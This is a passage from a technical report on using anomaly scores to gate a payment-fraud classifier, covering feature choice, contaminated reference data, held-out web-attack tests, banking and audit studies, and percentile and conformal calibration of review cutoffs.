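The payments at (2, −2) and (2, 2) are equally far from the average in a straight line, but the first has a Mahalanobis distance of 8.9 and the second 2.1, because large amounts normally come from accounts that spend a lot. The payment at (8, 8) has a distance of 8.2, even though the autoencoder rebuilt it perfectly. This is why the 2018 paper on handwritten digits added the Mahalanobis distance of the code to the reconstruction error. The combination improved detection in most of the paper's tests.

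The method assumes that normal payments cluster around a single centre. If half of all payments are lunches for about 20 euros and half are rents of about 1,000 euros, the mean is 510 euros. A payment of exactly 510 euros then has a distance of 0 from the centre, even if nobody has ever made one, whereas a neighbour method would flag it.

### How the choice of features changes the score

No method can flag an oddity that the features do not record. Sattarov and colleagues applied 13 detectors to a public set of vehicle insurance claims, of which 6% were fraudulent. They measured each ranking by PR-AUC, which is similar to Average Precision, and all 13 detectors scored between 0.117 and 0.144. Because half the honest claims went into training, frauds made up 11.3% of the test claims, so a random ranking would have scored about 0.113. The similar results suggest that most of these frauds were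 not unusual in the recorded fields, whichever definition of "unusual" the detector used.

Payment data mix numbers with categories, such as merchant type or currency. One-hot encoding, a standard way to turn categories into numbers, gives each possible value its own column of zeros and ones. With 5,000 merchants, this adds 5,000 columns and places all merchants equally far apart, so a bakery is as far from another bakery as from a casino. AnoMATE, an autoencoder built for such data, instead learns an embedding, a short list of numbers for each category, which can place similar categories close together. Embeddings used 40% to 47% fewer model parameters than one-hot encoding on the three public datasets, but detection hardly changed, though it improved by 5% on the loan records.

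AnoMATE also measures error differently by field type, using squared error for numbers and dates, and the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true value for categories. A merchant type with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the error, slightly more than the 6.25 from the unusual amount in the earlier example. A rare but harmless merchant type can therefore raise the score as much as a very large payment. Analysts can see the cause because AnoMATE reports each field's error and the value it expected. Sattarov and colleagues developed AnoMATE mainly to find errors and economic irregularities in supervisory data, and the labels on their loan records mark reporting errors, not fraud.

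Adding features can hide an anomaly. The three-feature payment's squared errors totaled 10.34. If engineers add 47 features that the network rebuilds perfectly, the mean error falls from 3.45 to 0.21, even though the payment is no more normal. Operators can give some features more influence than others. *Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* (2026) does this by changing the direction of the random cuts. When more of the cuts run parallel to a feature's axis, points with odd values on that feature take longer to isolate.

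Some features compare a payment with the whole population and others with the customer's own history. A payment of 900 euros is 58 standard deviations above average for a customer whose payments average 30 euros with a standard deviation of 15. It is only half a standard deviation above average for a customer whose payments average 800 euros with a standard deviation of 200. A score based only on the raw amount would be the same for both. The Fraud Detection Handbook's features include each customer's number of payments and average amount over the past 1, 7 and 30 days. Engineers can also add the difference between the payment and the customer's average. This especially helps an isolation forest, because a single cut on that difference can separate payments that are unusual for the customer.

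Some fraud is visible only across several payments. If a thief tests a stolen card with fifteen one-euro purchases in ten minutes, each purchase looks ordinary on its own. A count of recent payments reveals the burst, but not the order of events, such as a password change followed by a new delivery address and then an expensive purchase. Sattarov and colleagues acknowledge that AnoMATE makes little use of sequences. Engineers can summarise a pattern in a feature, such as the time between opening an account and making the first purchase, but only if they know what to look for.

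Fraud labels can also affect an anomaly score through its input features, even though the score is meant to be computed without them. The Handbook's autoencoder receives the recent fraud rate at each payment terminal. Moradi and colleagues use target encoding for fields with many categories, such as the customer's city. Target encoding normally replaces each category with the average label of its past cases. Such features may improve detection, but they make the anomaly score more like the classifier's score, so the two are more likely to be wrong about the same payments.

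### When the reference data contain fraud

Sattarov and colleagues warn that their scores may get worse if many anomalies contaminate the training data. Payment firms can remove only the frauds they know about. An isolation forest should be fairly robust even if the firm removes none, because at a fraud rate of 0.2%, a sample of 256 transactions contains about half a fraud on average. Neighbour methods are more vulnerable to repeated fraud, because k near-copies of a fraud are enough to make another look normal, however large the rest of the dataset is.

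When fraud is common in the reference data, honest cases can get higher anomaly scores than fraudulent ones. *ZAPs* (SP, S and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built by the company Zeru Finance, that distributes rewards to users of blockchain-based financial services and reduces the share of suspected bots. It was tested on crypto wallets, not card payments. In one experiment, the researchers fitted an isolation forest on 1,073 malicious and 383 honest wallets together. Its ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious wallet scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, was 0.250, compared with 0.5 for a random score. The honest wallet therefore looked more unusual in three out of four such pairs.

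This happened because the malicious wallets were the majority and resembled one another. They had a median of 21 transactions, compared with 499 for the honest wallets, so the forest isolated the busy honest users. When the researchers fitted the forest on honest wallets only, the ROC-AUC rose to 0.638. They acknowledge that their honest sample contains too many heavy users, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Card fraud is far too rare to reverse the scores across a whole payment firm, but it might reverse them in a small group, such as the customers of one shop set up for fraud.

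ZAPs also contains an autoencoder trained only on malicious wallets. This turns the meaning of the error around, because a low error now indicates that a wallet resembles known attackers. The system converts the error into a suspicion score:

P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^z), with z = (error(x) − mean error) / standard deviation.

The mean and standard deviation of the error come from the malicious training wallets. A wallet whose error equals that mean scores 0.5, and one whose error is two standard deviations higher scores 0.12. The autoencoder had a ROC-AUC of 0.891 on malicious wallets that were not in its training data. Combining it with the isolation forest fitted on honest wallets raised this to 0.923. The gain may be overstated, because 0.923 is the best result from a range of possible weights.

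This kind of score cannot serve as an anomaly gate. It measures resemblance to known fraud, which is close to what the classifier already does, and a new type of fraud could get a high error and so be treated as honest. SP and colleagues note that a model trained on known attacks can miss new ones, while an isolation forest can miss bots that keep within typical ranges. They also note that the autoencoder isn't trained to rebuild honest wallets badly. Its code has 16 numbers for 10 features, so it could rebuild an honest wallet well and flag it as fraud.

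### Unusual, fraudulent and likely to be misclassified

These are three different properties of a payment. An anomaly score measures the first, the classifier estimates the second, and premise 2 requires a score that tracks the third. Three cases show how these properties can differ from one another.

If a thief copies the cardholder's habits and buys groceries at the usual shop, at the usual time and for the usual amount, the classifier will probably approve the payment, and none of the four methods would give it a high anomaly score. The Handbook notes that some fraud follows patterns that are "not necessarily rare". A better method would not help, because the recorded payment is the same as an honest one, but it might help to add a feature that records something the thief has failed to copy, such as the cardholder's phone.

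A customer on honeymoon pays 2,400 euros to a hotel on another continent and then books a seaplane. These payments are extremely unusual compared with the customer's previous two years of groceries and train tickets. Breunig and colleagues quote the statistician Hawkins, who defined an outlier as an observation that differs enough to suggest it was "generated by a different mechanism". Honeymoon spending fits that definition, but it isn't fraud. The classifier may well approve the payments correctly, since its training data can include thousands of legitimate holidays. In that case, a review adds cost and may mean phoning the customer at night.

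The first payment from a new account has no history for comparison, so its score depends on how engineers fill the gaps. An ordinary 60-euro purchase looks like a sudden jump if they set the customer's average spending to zero, but normal if they use the population average. Suppose first payments make up 2% of all payments and all score higher than any other payment. A 99th percentile cutoff would then withhold about half of them and nothing else. Yet the classifier may be quite reliable on first payments, having learned from millions of them. An operator can avoid the problem by comparing first payments only with other first payments, so that a high score indicates an odd purchase rather than just a new customer.

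## How well the score finds new fraud

An anomaly gate helps catch new fraud if the classifier confidently approves some of it (premise 1) and the anomaly score ranks those cases high (premise 2). The closest test of both premises comes from web security, where researchers removed entire attack types from the training data. Studies of money laundering, accounting records and the abuse of security products add evidence on premise 2.

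### Three kinds of out-of-distribution transaction

An out-of-distribution transaction comes from a different process than the model's training data. In payments, the cause can be a new fraud method, such as tricking customers into making transfers themselves. It can also be a harmless change in customer behaviour, such as when a city replaces its paper train tickets with an app that charges for each journey. Or it may be a data fault, such as when a terminal reports cents as euros and records a 9-euro lunch as 900 euros.

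The firm should stop the fraud, let the passengers pay and repair the terminal. A gate treats all three cases the same way, because the anomaly score measures only how far the recorded values are from the reference data. The gate sends the lunch payment to a fraud analyst, who can't repair the terminal.

Harmless causes can easily produce more withheld cases than fraud does. A new fraud method may begin with a handful of payments, while a new app or a fault in one type of card terminal affects thousands of them at once. Even when nothing has changed, the gate withholds ordinary payments whose scores happen to exceed the cutoff.

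Web traffic contains the same mixture. Kisielewicz and colleagues searched 64,068 ordinary web requests for patterns that trigger attack-detection rules and found 503 matches. Most came from normal page behaviour, including templates that a page had failed to fill in, which is a data fault. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning*, which describes a system at the security company CrowdStrike, notes that a rare but legitimate company VPN can raise the anomaly score.

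### Seven attack families held out in turn

Kisielewicz and colleagues tested how a fast model handles a type of web attack it was not trained on. The fast model is like the fraud classifier, and escalating a request to a slower tier is like withholding a payment for review. If the fast model closes a request instead of escalating it, the request goes through without further examination, as an approved payment does.

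The ordinary requests came from a recording of people using 692 real websites. The attacks belonged to seven families: cross-site scripting, path traversal, command execution, SQL injection, Log4Shell, XML external entities and Shellshock. In path traversal, an attacker requests a file outside the folder the server is meant to share. Log4Shell exploits a flaw in a widely used logging library.

In the original benchmark, every attack had the same request format, so a classifier could separate attacks from ordinary traffic perfectly by format alone. The researchers removed this shortcut by inserting each attack into one field of a real request. A classifier given everything except the field contents then did no better than chance.

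They held out one family at a time. Training, calibration and every threshold used only ordinary requests and the other six families, and the held-out family appeared only in the test. They fitted several kinds of model:

- ModernBERT, a language model with 149 million parameters, learned from 8,000 ordinary requests and all the training attacks from the six known families.
- An n-gram model, a logistic regression on short sequences of characters, learned from the full training data for the same six families.
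- An anomaly baseline learned from ordinary requests only. For each named field, it models the length of the value and its mix of characters, and a request's score is the largest anomaly among its fields.

In the main comparison, every model had a 5% benign budget, so it could escalate 5% of ordinary requests. The threshold was the 95th percentile of scores on ordinary calibration requests, which makes the anomaly baseline effectively an anomaly gate.

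#### Confident errors on new attacks

Premise 1 held for path traversal. Over 10 training runs, ModernBERT gave 37% to 60% of held-out traversal attacks an attack probability below 0.05, and escalated 50% to 81% of them. These probabilities treat attacks and ordinary requests as equally common, so they would be even lower in real traffic, where attacks are rare. ModernBERT escalated 99.8% of traversal attacks when the training data included that family, but only 55.4% of the same attacks when it did not. For the n-gram model, the share fell from 97.3% to 2.1%.

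The size of the problem varied by attack family. ModernBERT gave a probability below 0.05 to 3% of held-out cross-site scripting attacks, but to between 12% and 51% of held-out Log4Shell attacks. The average across the three largest families (cross-site scripting, path traversal and command execution) was 21%, compared with 1% for known attacks. Other calibration methods did not solve the problem.

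Performance on known attacks did not predict which training runs would do badly on new ones. When traversal was held out, every run escalated at least 98.4% of known attacks. But three runs with the same data, settings and random seed escalated 53%, 55% and 81% of traversal attacks, because training on a graphics processor is not exactly repeatable. Averaging the probabilities from all 10 runs did not remove the confident errors. The combined model escalated 75% of traversal attacks but still gave 38% of them a probability below 0.05.

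A classifier can confidently mistake an attack for an ordinary request and still give it a higher attack probability than most ordinary requests. In ModernBERT's three main runs, the 5% threshold for the traversal test fell between 0.023 and 0.031, so the model escalated some attacks with probabilities below 0.05. These made up 9% to 14% of the held-out traversal attacks. A payment firm could likewise find some confidently approved fraud without an anomaly score, by reviewing the approvals with the highest fraud probabilities.

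A held-out test can also make a classifier look better than it is. In a set of web attacks from 2007, ModernBERT escalated at least 83% of the attacks in every held-out family. But in four of the six families, 70% to 99% of the attacks contained a run of encoded spaces that appeared in only 0.1% of ordinary requests. A classifier could learn this trace from the known families and use it to recognise the held-out one. Simulated frauds might share a similar trace if one program generates them all.

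#### What the anomaly baseline caught

Within the 5% budget, the anomaly baseline escalated between 46% and 94% of each of the seven held-out families, less than ModernBERT did in every case. The table also shows results for a 0.1% budget, which is closer to what a payment firm could afford to review.

| Held-out family (number of test attacks) | Anomaly baseline, 5% | ModernBERT, 5% | n-gram model, 5% | Anomaly baseline, 0.1% | ModernBERT, 0.1% |
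|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting (2,839) | 63% | 98% | 88% | 39% | 68% |
| Path traversal (2,858) | 46% | 56% | 3% | 32% | 6% |
| Command execution (1,162) | 56% | 98% | 86% | 33% | 94% |
| SQL injection (427) | 55% | 94% | 68% | 30% | 79% |
| Log4Shell (104) | 60% | 82% | 36% | 30% | 31% |
| XML external entities (35) | 94% | 100% | 94% | 63% | 97% |
| Shellshock (23) | 70% | 100% | 91% | 43% | 100% |

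ModernBERT's figures at 5% are averages of its three main runs. Its figures at 0.1% come from the single run that escalated the most traversal at 5%.

The anomaly baseline beat a trained classifier only on the attacks that the classifier detected worst. It beat the n-gram model on traversal and Log4Shell, and at the 0.1% budget it escalated 32% of traversal attacks, compared with 6% for ModernBERT. If the same traversal rates applied to a firm with 100,000 legitimate payments and 10 new frauds a day, reviewers with a 5% budget would check about 5,000 legitimate payments a day to find four or five frauds, while those with a 0.1% budget would check 100 to find about three.

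Other ways of choosing requests did much better. A standard set of hand-written rules escalated 81% to 100% of each family within the 5% budget. Jev and Clef, two commercial models that answer a typed question with a probability, escalated at least 97.6% of every family without training on the operator's own attacks. However, their makers haven't fully disclosed their training data, which may include these public attacks.

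These results compare each score on its own, but a gate adds an anomaly score to a classifier, so the score's usefulness depends on how many of the classifier's misses it would catch. ModernBERT missed 44% of traversal and the anomaly baseline escalated 46% of it, so the baseline could have caught anywhere from almost none to nearly all of ModernBERT's misses.

Kisielewicz and colleagues tested a combination of this kind with a different anomaly score. They measured the Mahalanobis distance from ModernBERT's internal representation of a request to the average of the closest training class. The classes were ordinary traffic and each known attack family. They escalated a request if either its attack probability or its distance exceeded a threshold. Both kinds of escalation counted toward the 5% budget, so adding the distance meant raising the probability threshold.

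In the run used for this test, adding the gate raised the share of held-out traversal requests escalated from 81% to 87%. The share fell from 96% to 92% for Log4Shell and stayed about the same for the other five families. The distance alone escalated 83% of traversal but only 43% of command execution and 22% of Shellshock. With the gate, part of the budget went to unusual requests instead of some that the classifier already suspected, which helped only where the classifier was weak. This is the most direct evidence on the value of adding a gate, but it comes from a single run, the one with the least room for improvement on traversal.

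#### How ordinary traffic and features changed the result

The anomaly baseline performed much better when ordinary traffic was more uniform. When the ordinary traffic was simulated requests to a single online shop, it escalated 81% of traversal attacks and 98% of Log4Shell attacks within the 5% budget. It escalated 46% and 60% on the main data, which came from thousands of servers, where strange-looking values are common. A payment firm might therefore get better results by scoring similar customers or merchants together, as long as each group has enough data.

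The score also failed when an attack was in a part of the request that it didn't measure. In a separate test, it escalated 60% of Log4Shell attacks in an ordinary field, but only 4% when the researchers moved the same attacks to a request header, which describes the browser or the connection.

The researchers also tested the models on 423 exploits for software flaws from 2025 and 2026. The anomaly baseline escalated 11% of them, and ModernBERT escalated 68%. Some of these exploits closely resemble normal use. For instance, a reviewer may need to know the application's state to tell whether a password reset is an attack.

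These numbers do not transfer directly to payments. The baseline follows a simple design from 2003, and a modern detector might do better. But fraud may be harder to detect as an anomaly than these attacks were, because many web attacks contain strings of characters that customers rarely type, while a thief can use a stolen card to buy the same things an honest customer would.

### Evidence from financial transactions

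*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* compares a classifier with several anomaly detectors on the same transactions. The data are 9.5 million simulated transactions that include 17 types of laundering, and despite the title, none come from Rwanda. The researchers trained on the earliest transactions, chose settings on a middle period and tested on the latest. They did not hold out any type of laundering, so the classifier had an advantage it would not have against a new type.

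The test period contained about 1,697 laundering transactions among 1.43 million. The table shows what each method found when it flagged roughly one transaction in 10,000, except the classifier, which flagged half as many. The counts for the anomaly detectors were calculated from the reported rates.

| Method | Transactions flagged | Laundering found |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 72 | 64 |
| Autoencoder | 161 | 43 |
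| Local outlier factor | 154 | 24 |
| Isolation forest | 128 | 1 |

The autoencoder did far better than chance, since 161 transactions picked at random would usually contain no laundering. But the classifier found more laundering with fewer than half as many alerts. With a larger review budget of 5% of transactions, the classifier found 34% of the laundering, the local outlier factor 13% and the autoencoder 11%. Random selection would have found 5%.

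The researchers then trained a model to combine the scores from all the classifiers and anomaly detectors. At the chosen threshold, the combined model found 59 laundering transactions and raised six false alarms, while the best classifier alone found 64 and raised eight. The combined model gave almost no weight to the anomaly scores. Like the PaySim test described earlier, this experiment did not test a gate.

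Still, a gate seems unlikely to catch much of the laundering that the classifier missed. Of its 1,633 misses, 1,034 were between 1,000 and 10,000 currency units. According to the paper, transactions in this range were neither unusual in amount nor rare in timing. If so, many of the misses resemble familiar transactions that the classifier scores with high confidence, so neither a score band nor an anomaly gate would catch them.

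#### A bank's most unusual accounts

In *MAD*, Paoletti, Giobergia and colleagues (2025) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to study more than two billion transactions made by real customers over eight months. They ranked whole accounts, rather than single payments, by how unusual their cash activity was over a month. They compared anomaly detectors with the bank's rule-based system, but not with a classifier trained on past laundering.

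The researchers had to judge the ranking against a list of suspicious accounts that left out any laundering nobody had noticed. They counted an account as suspicious if it appeared in a report that the bank had sent to the financial intelligence unit, the government agency that receives such reports, and the agency had not set the report aside as uninteresting.

Paoletti and colleagues took the 550 highest-ranked accounts each month, about as many as the rule-based system flagged. The best detector, the local outlier factor, had a precision of 8.9% and a recall of 5.4%, against 1.3% and 0.8% for the rules. It found more than 200 reports by branch managers that the rules had missed, but still missed 96.8% of branch managers' reports. The managers knew things about their customers that the transaction data did not contain. The researchers chose the detectors' settings using the same list of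 reports, which may have made the results look better.

Experts at the bank looked for unreported laundering in 100 accounts that were not on the list, 50 ranked highly by the local outlier factor and 50 by an autoencoder. They considered 28 worth further investigation. The other 72 were real outliers but unrelated to laundering. Some belonged to people who mixed personal and business money or gave large wedding gifts, and others may have involved payment for undeclared work.

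Even the 28 were unconfirmed leads. About 5.7% of the cases the bank's investigators find interesting end in a report that the agency keeps open. At that rate, the 28 would produce one or two such reports. In this sample, premise 2 held in a weak sense, because some of the most unusual accounts deserved attention but most were harmless.

Later results from live use were better. From November 2024, the bank sent investigators 50 accounts a month selected using the local outlier factor. Investigators passed 36 of the first 68 to a second stage, where colleagues judged 9 of 23 suspicious enough to continue. Multiplying the two rates suggests that about 21% of selected accounts would pass both stages, compared with 1.2% for the rule-based system. The sample is small, but it does not depend on the list used to choose the settings. A filter also helped by removing accounts that moved too little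 money to interest investigators.

### Product abuse and the top 20% of alerts

CrowdStrike's system looks for attackers who misuse the company's own security products, for example by switching off alerts in a customer's account. In historical data, its isolation forest ranked all the known malicious events among the most unusual 20% of events, and 40% of the malicious events among the most unusual 2.5%. A random ranking would, on average, have placed 20% and 2.5% of the malicious events in those groups.

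At the cutoff used for the first result, a payment firm with 100,000 transactions a day would have to review 20,000 of them. The historical data also contained only 28 known cases of abuse, some of which came from attacks that the company's own staff had staged. Staged attacks can only represent methods that the staff already thought of.

The complete system found 39% of the 28 cases, while the existing rules found 4%. The developers had tuned the system on the same data, so a five-month trial on new events is more informative. In that trial, investigators confirmed 23 of the 173 alerts they checked, or 13%, compared with 3.7% for the rules. The rules had not marked 19 of those 23 cases as serious.

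However, the system generated these alerts by combining the anomaly score with five risk scores based on investigators' knowledge. The trial supports using an anomaly score together with other evidence of abuse, but it can't show how many cases the isolation forest would have found by itself within the same number of reviews.

### Which kinds of anomaly reach a reviewer

A detector can find many anomalies and still miss whole types. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev, 2026) examines this problem in company accounts, where auditors can check only a small share of the entries. Gronewald and colleagues inserted five types of artificial anomaly into four real ledgers, which ranged from 3,461 to 279,975 entries. They also used a synthetic ledger of 102,429 entries with eight types of marked anomaly.

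On the largest real ledger, an autoencoder and two similar detectors each placed an average of 98 anomalies among their 100 highest-ranked entries, but at least 95.8 of the 98 were of a single type, entries posted to an account that nobody had used before. The detectors found these because one-hot encoding gave each new account its own column, which they could not reconstruct. When accounts were encoded by how often they appeared, the detectors largely missed a related type of anomaly.

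Gronewald and colleagues therefore use a measure that limits how much credit a detector can get for each type. With 100 reviews and five types that each have at least 20 anomalies, every type gets a limit of 20. The measure, called fair-share type recall, is

FSR = average over types of min(hits of that type, limit) / limit.

A list with 96 anomalies of one type and one each of two others scores (1 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 5 = 0.22. A list with only 33 anomalies, 11 each of three types, scores (0.55 + 0.55 + 0.55) / 5 = 0.33. On the largest ledger, a nearest-neighbour detector found only a third as many anomalies as the leading three detectors but had a higher fair-share score (at least 0.284, compared with at most 0.226 for the leading three).

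On the synthetic ledger, two detectors that examine each field separately found at least one example of each of the eight anomaly types within the first 1,386 entries. The nearest-neighbour detector found the most anomalies in the first 1,000 entries, but did not find one type, incorrect links between entries, until entry 4,641. A classifier trained on labelled examples also missed this type in the first 1,000 entries, which suggests that the features of a single entry did not contain enough information to reveal it.

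Reviewer feedback increased the number of anomalies found more than their variety. A detector that learned from each round of reviews raised its average from 40.0 to 68.3 anomalies per 100 reviews of the synthetic ledger, but the average number of types rose only from 2.7 to 3.0. Reviewers labeled the cases the detector ranked highest, so the labels were mostly for anomalies it could already find. A payment firm that retrains its anomaly model only on withheld cases could have the same problem.

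The researchers or a data generator designed the anomalies in these ledgers, so every type could be counted. A payment firm can run a similar test with its known types of fraud, but it can't calculate a fair share for a type it has never seen.

### Why no score can find every new fraud

The differences between detectors in these studies reflect a general limit. Reference data describe ordinary payments, so a firm cannot use them to predict which features future fraud will have. If an anomaly gate withholds 1% of ordinary payments, and a new type of fraud has the same recorded features as those payments, the gate will withhold 1% of the fraud too, which is no better than random selection. If all the new frauds score below the cutoff, the gate will withhold none of them.

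A better detector does not remove this limit. Suppose two gates each withhold 1% of ordinary payments, but not the same 1%. Each gate does better against fraud that resembles the payments only it withholds. Neither is better against every possible fraud, so the choice between them depends on an assumption about what fraudsters will do. Such an assumption can be reasonable. For example, thieves often want to spend quickly on a stolen card, which favours features that measure sudden increases in spending.

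A new type of fraud can even get lower anomaly scores than ordinary cases. Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the same effect in *Testing the Test*, using three image collections, each with 10 classes such as animals or vehicles. They treated one class at a time as the anomaly and fitted three detectors (nearest neighbours, an isolation forest and the local outlier factor) on the other nine. They then measured the ROC-AUC for each held-out class, where a value below 0.5 means that its images tend to get lower anomaly scores than the rest.

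Averaged over the three detectors, this reversal happened for 43% of held-out classes in CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) when the detectors used raw pixels, and for 50% when they used features learned by a neural network. In Fashion-MNIST (simple pictures of clothing), the figures were 3% and 23%. Learned features made reversals more common in these tests.

Overlap between the classes explains the difference. Ascárate and colleagues measured how many of each picture's nearest neighbours belonged to another class. The average was about 24% for Fashion-MNIST and 76% to 79% for CIFAR-10. With 10 classes of equal size, the average would be about 90% if a picture's class had no relation to its neighbours' classes. When a held-out class overlaps the normal ones, many of its members fall in crowded regions and get low anomaly scores, while rare members of the normal classes get high scores.

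In the crypto wallet case described earlier, where the score was reversed, suspected bots made up most of the reference data. Here the detectors learned only from normal classes, so a payment firm could remove every fraud from its reference data and still get a reversed score. Ordinary payments also include many types, such as rent, groceries and travel. A fraud made up of small online purchases could fall among the most common payments and score lower than honest customers' rare purchases.

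Reversing the score for all payments would not help, because some held-out classes scored higher than the normal ones and others lower. An operator would need to know the type of fraud to tell whether a high or a low score was suspicious. Ascárate and colleagues present this as a warning about tests that hold out one class, and recommend checking the overlap before interpreting them. A payment firm could make the same check for each known type of fraud, using equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate payments. Without that balance, nearly all of a fraud's neighbours could be legitimate simply because fraud is rare.

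## What a percentile cutoff fixes and what it leaves open

An anomaly gate is workable only if analysts can review the cases it withholds. Premise 3, that the percentile cutoff keeps the number of reviews manageable, is mostly true in stable conditions, because nearly all payments are legitimate and the cutoff determines what share of them the gate withholds. But reviews can still jump when customers change their habits, and the cutoff doesn't determine how much fraud the gate withholds or how many reviews find fraud.

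### Workload and precision

Let α be the share of legitimate payments that score above the cutoff, h the share of frauds that do, and π the fraud rate. Then

share of payments withheld = α(1 − π) + hπ

precision of the reviews = hπ / [α(1 − π) + hπ].

The operator sets α by choosing the percentile but cannot control the fraud rate π. The value of h depends on the anomaly scores the detector gives to frauds. In the invented example, α is 1%, h is 40% and π is 0.2%. A gate applied to every transaction then withholds 1,078 cases. Of these, 7.4% are frauds, and only 1.9% are frauds that the classifier would have missed.

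If the cutoff stays fixed, the number of reviews depends only slightly on h, the share of fraud that scores above it. If no fraud scored above the cutoff, analysts would review 998 payments and find no fraud. If all of it did, they would review 1,198 payments, and one in six would be fraud. The workload differs by only a fifth between these extremes, so a firm can plan its staffing while knowing very little about fraud. But the percentile doesn't show whether the reviews are worth doing. It also fixes the share of payments reviewed, not the number, so a holiday sale that doubles payments also doubles reviews.

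Withholding even a small share of payments can create a lot of manual review at a large bank. *Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) describes a fraud classifier at a European retail bank that handles about 4.2 million card payments a day, of which 0.08% are fraudulent. The paper first presents the system as deployed but later calls it a "representative system profile" rather than a specific production deployment, so the figures illustrate a plausible scale. At the stated recall of 83%, the classifier misses about 570 of 3,360 frauds a day. The system has no anomaly gate, but the table shows how many payments one would withhold if it covered every payment.

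| Percentile cutoff | Legitimate payments withheld per day | Missed frauds as a share of reviews, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 42,000 | 1.3% |
| 99.5% | about 21,000 | 2.6% |
| 99.9% | about 4,200 | 12% |

The last column assumes that all 570 missed frauds score above the cutoff, which becomes less likely as the cutoff rises. At five minutes a case, 42,000 reviews would take 3,500 analyst hours a day, so a bank of this size would probably need a cutoff well above the 99th percentile.

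### Why the cutoff needs separate calibration data

If engineers take the percentile from the anomaly model's scores on its own training transactions, the cutoff will usually be too low. An autoencoder learns some quirks of its training transactions and reconstructs them more accurately than new ones, so more than 1% of new legitimate payments exceed the 99th percentile of the training scores. If a nearest-neighbour detector compares each reference payment with a set that includes the payment itself, the nearest neighbour is always at distance 0. Every percentile of the training scores is then 0, and the gate withholds nearly every new payment. An isolation forest should be affected less, because each tree uses only a small sample of the data.

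With a calibration set, the operator can express how unusual a payment is as a conformal p-value. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse this method and give the manual review of suspicious payments as an example of its use. For n calibration scores, with high scores meaning unusual,

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above the score of x) / (n + 1).

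Suppose there are 999 calibration scores and four of them are at least as high as a new payment's score. The payment's p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. A gate with α set to 1% withholds payments with a p-value of 0.01 or less, so it withholds this one.

A new legitimate payment has a probability of at most α of getting a p-value of α or less. If the payment comes from the same source as the 999 calibration payments, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it lands in the top ten 1% of the time. This holds whatever the distribution of the scores or the quality of the detector. A detector that gave every payment a random score would have the same guarantee, so the guarantee does not show that a detector can catch fraud.

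The method has two conditions. The first is that the score must be trained independently of the calibration data, as *ConfHit* (2026) states in applying conformal methods to generative design. The second is exchangeability, which drift can break here as it can in the conformal method described earlier. For example, a calibration set from October is not exchangeable with December transactions if customers have started buying presents.

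A p-value of 0.005 means that about one legitimate payment in 200 scores at least this high. It is not the probability that the payment is legitimate, which also depends on the fraud rate and on how often frauds score this high.

#### Fixing precision instead of workload

Bates and colleagues also show how to control precision with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The operator collects a batch of m payments, sorts their p-values, and finds the largest r for which the rth smallest p-value is at most r × q / m. The operator then flags the r payments with the smallest p-values. On average, at most a share q of the flagged payments are legitimate. Bates and colleagues tested a refined version on a public set of card payments, using an isolation forest and a q of 20%. On average, 19.1% of flagged payments were legitimate, and the method found 67.9% of the frauds.

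However, frauds made up 10% of each test batch, and the procedure's threshold is much harder to meet when they are rare. To flag 100 of 100,000 payments with q at 20%, the 100th smallest p-value must be no more than 0.0002. About 80 frauds would then have to score higher than all but 0.02% of legitimate payments, but in the invented example they only score above the 99th percentile. The procedure also needs a whole batch before it can flag anything, and it sets no limit on the number of reviews, because an operator with a given detector can choose the workload or the precision but not both.

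### How much the calibration set matters

The 1% guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. The operator has only one set, and the cutoff it gives may be too high or too low.

Suppose the calibration set has 1,000 scores and the operator puts the cutoff at the 990th smallest. The scores divide the scale into 1,001 intervals, and a new legitimate payment is equally likely to fall into any of them. Eleven intervals are above the cutoff, so the gate withholds 11/1,001, or 1.1%, of legitimate payments on average. A cutoff at the 991st score would lower the average to 1.0%.

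For a particular calibration set, the true rate varies around that average. Bates and colleagues cite the exact result, which applies if the payments are independent and no scores are tied. In terms of the kth smallest of n scores, the true rate follows a beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1:

true rate ~ Beta(n + 1 − k, k).

For n = 1,000 and k = 990, the standard deviation is 0.33 percentage points. About 95% of calibration sets would give a true rate between 0.55% and 1.8%, or about 550 to 1,800 legitimate payments a day in the invented example. The error does not average out from day to day, because the firm uses the same cutoff until it recalibrates. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) likewise notes that the usual conformal guarantee controls only the mean, while the tail of the beta distribution determines how often an operator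 gets a bad calibration set.

A larger calibration set reduces the problem. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), if the cutoff is set on n calibration scores for an average review rate of α, the variance of the actual rate is α(1 − α)/(n + 2). With 100,000 scores and an α of 1%, the standard deviation is about 0.03 percentage points, or roughly 30 reviews a day. But the payments may not be independent. If many come from the same customers, they carry less information than 100,000 unrelated payments, and the real error is larger.

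The relative error depends mostly on the number of calibration scores above the cutoff, and is roughly 1 divided by the square root of that number. If the bank with 4.2 million daily payments could review only 500 of them, it could withhold only about 0.012%. Only 12 of 100,000 calibration scores would be above that cutoff, so the relative error would be about 29%. The bank would need over 800,000 scores to reduce the error to 10%.

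An operator who can't collect more data can choose a stricter cutoff. With 1,000 scores, a cutoff at the 995th gives a 93% chance that the true rate is at most 1%. The average rate is then only 0.6%, so on a typical day the firm would leave some of its review budget unused.

### A test on stable data

Bamashmoos and Khairullah (2026), in *LITH*, tested percentile cutoffs on simulated data from internet-connected sensors, cameras and actuators rather than on payment data. For each type of device, they trained an isolation forest on normal behaviour and set the cutoff using separate normal data. Normal behaviour drifted by only 2.5%, which suited a fixed cutoff.

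The 99th percentile cutoff withheld an average of 1.03% of normal observations over ten runs, close to the 1.02% expected from the beta distribution with about 3,333 calibration scores per device type. The table shows the results for all four cutoffs, including the share of observations from one attack that were withheld. In that attack, a compromised camera sends data to an outsider.

| Percentile cutoff | Normal observations withheld | Camera attacks withheld |
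|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5.27% | 86% |
| 97.5% | 2.63% | 78% |
| 99% | 1.03% | 66% |
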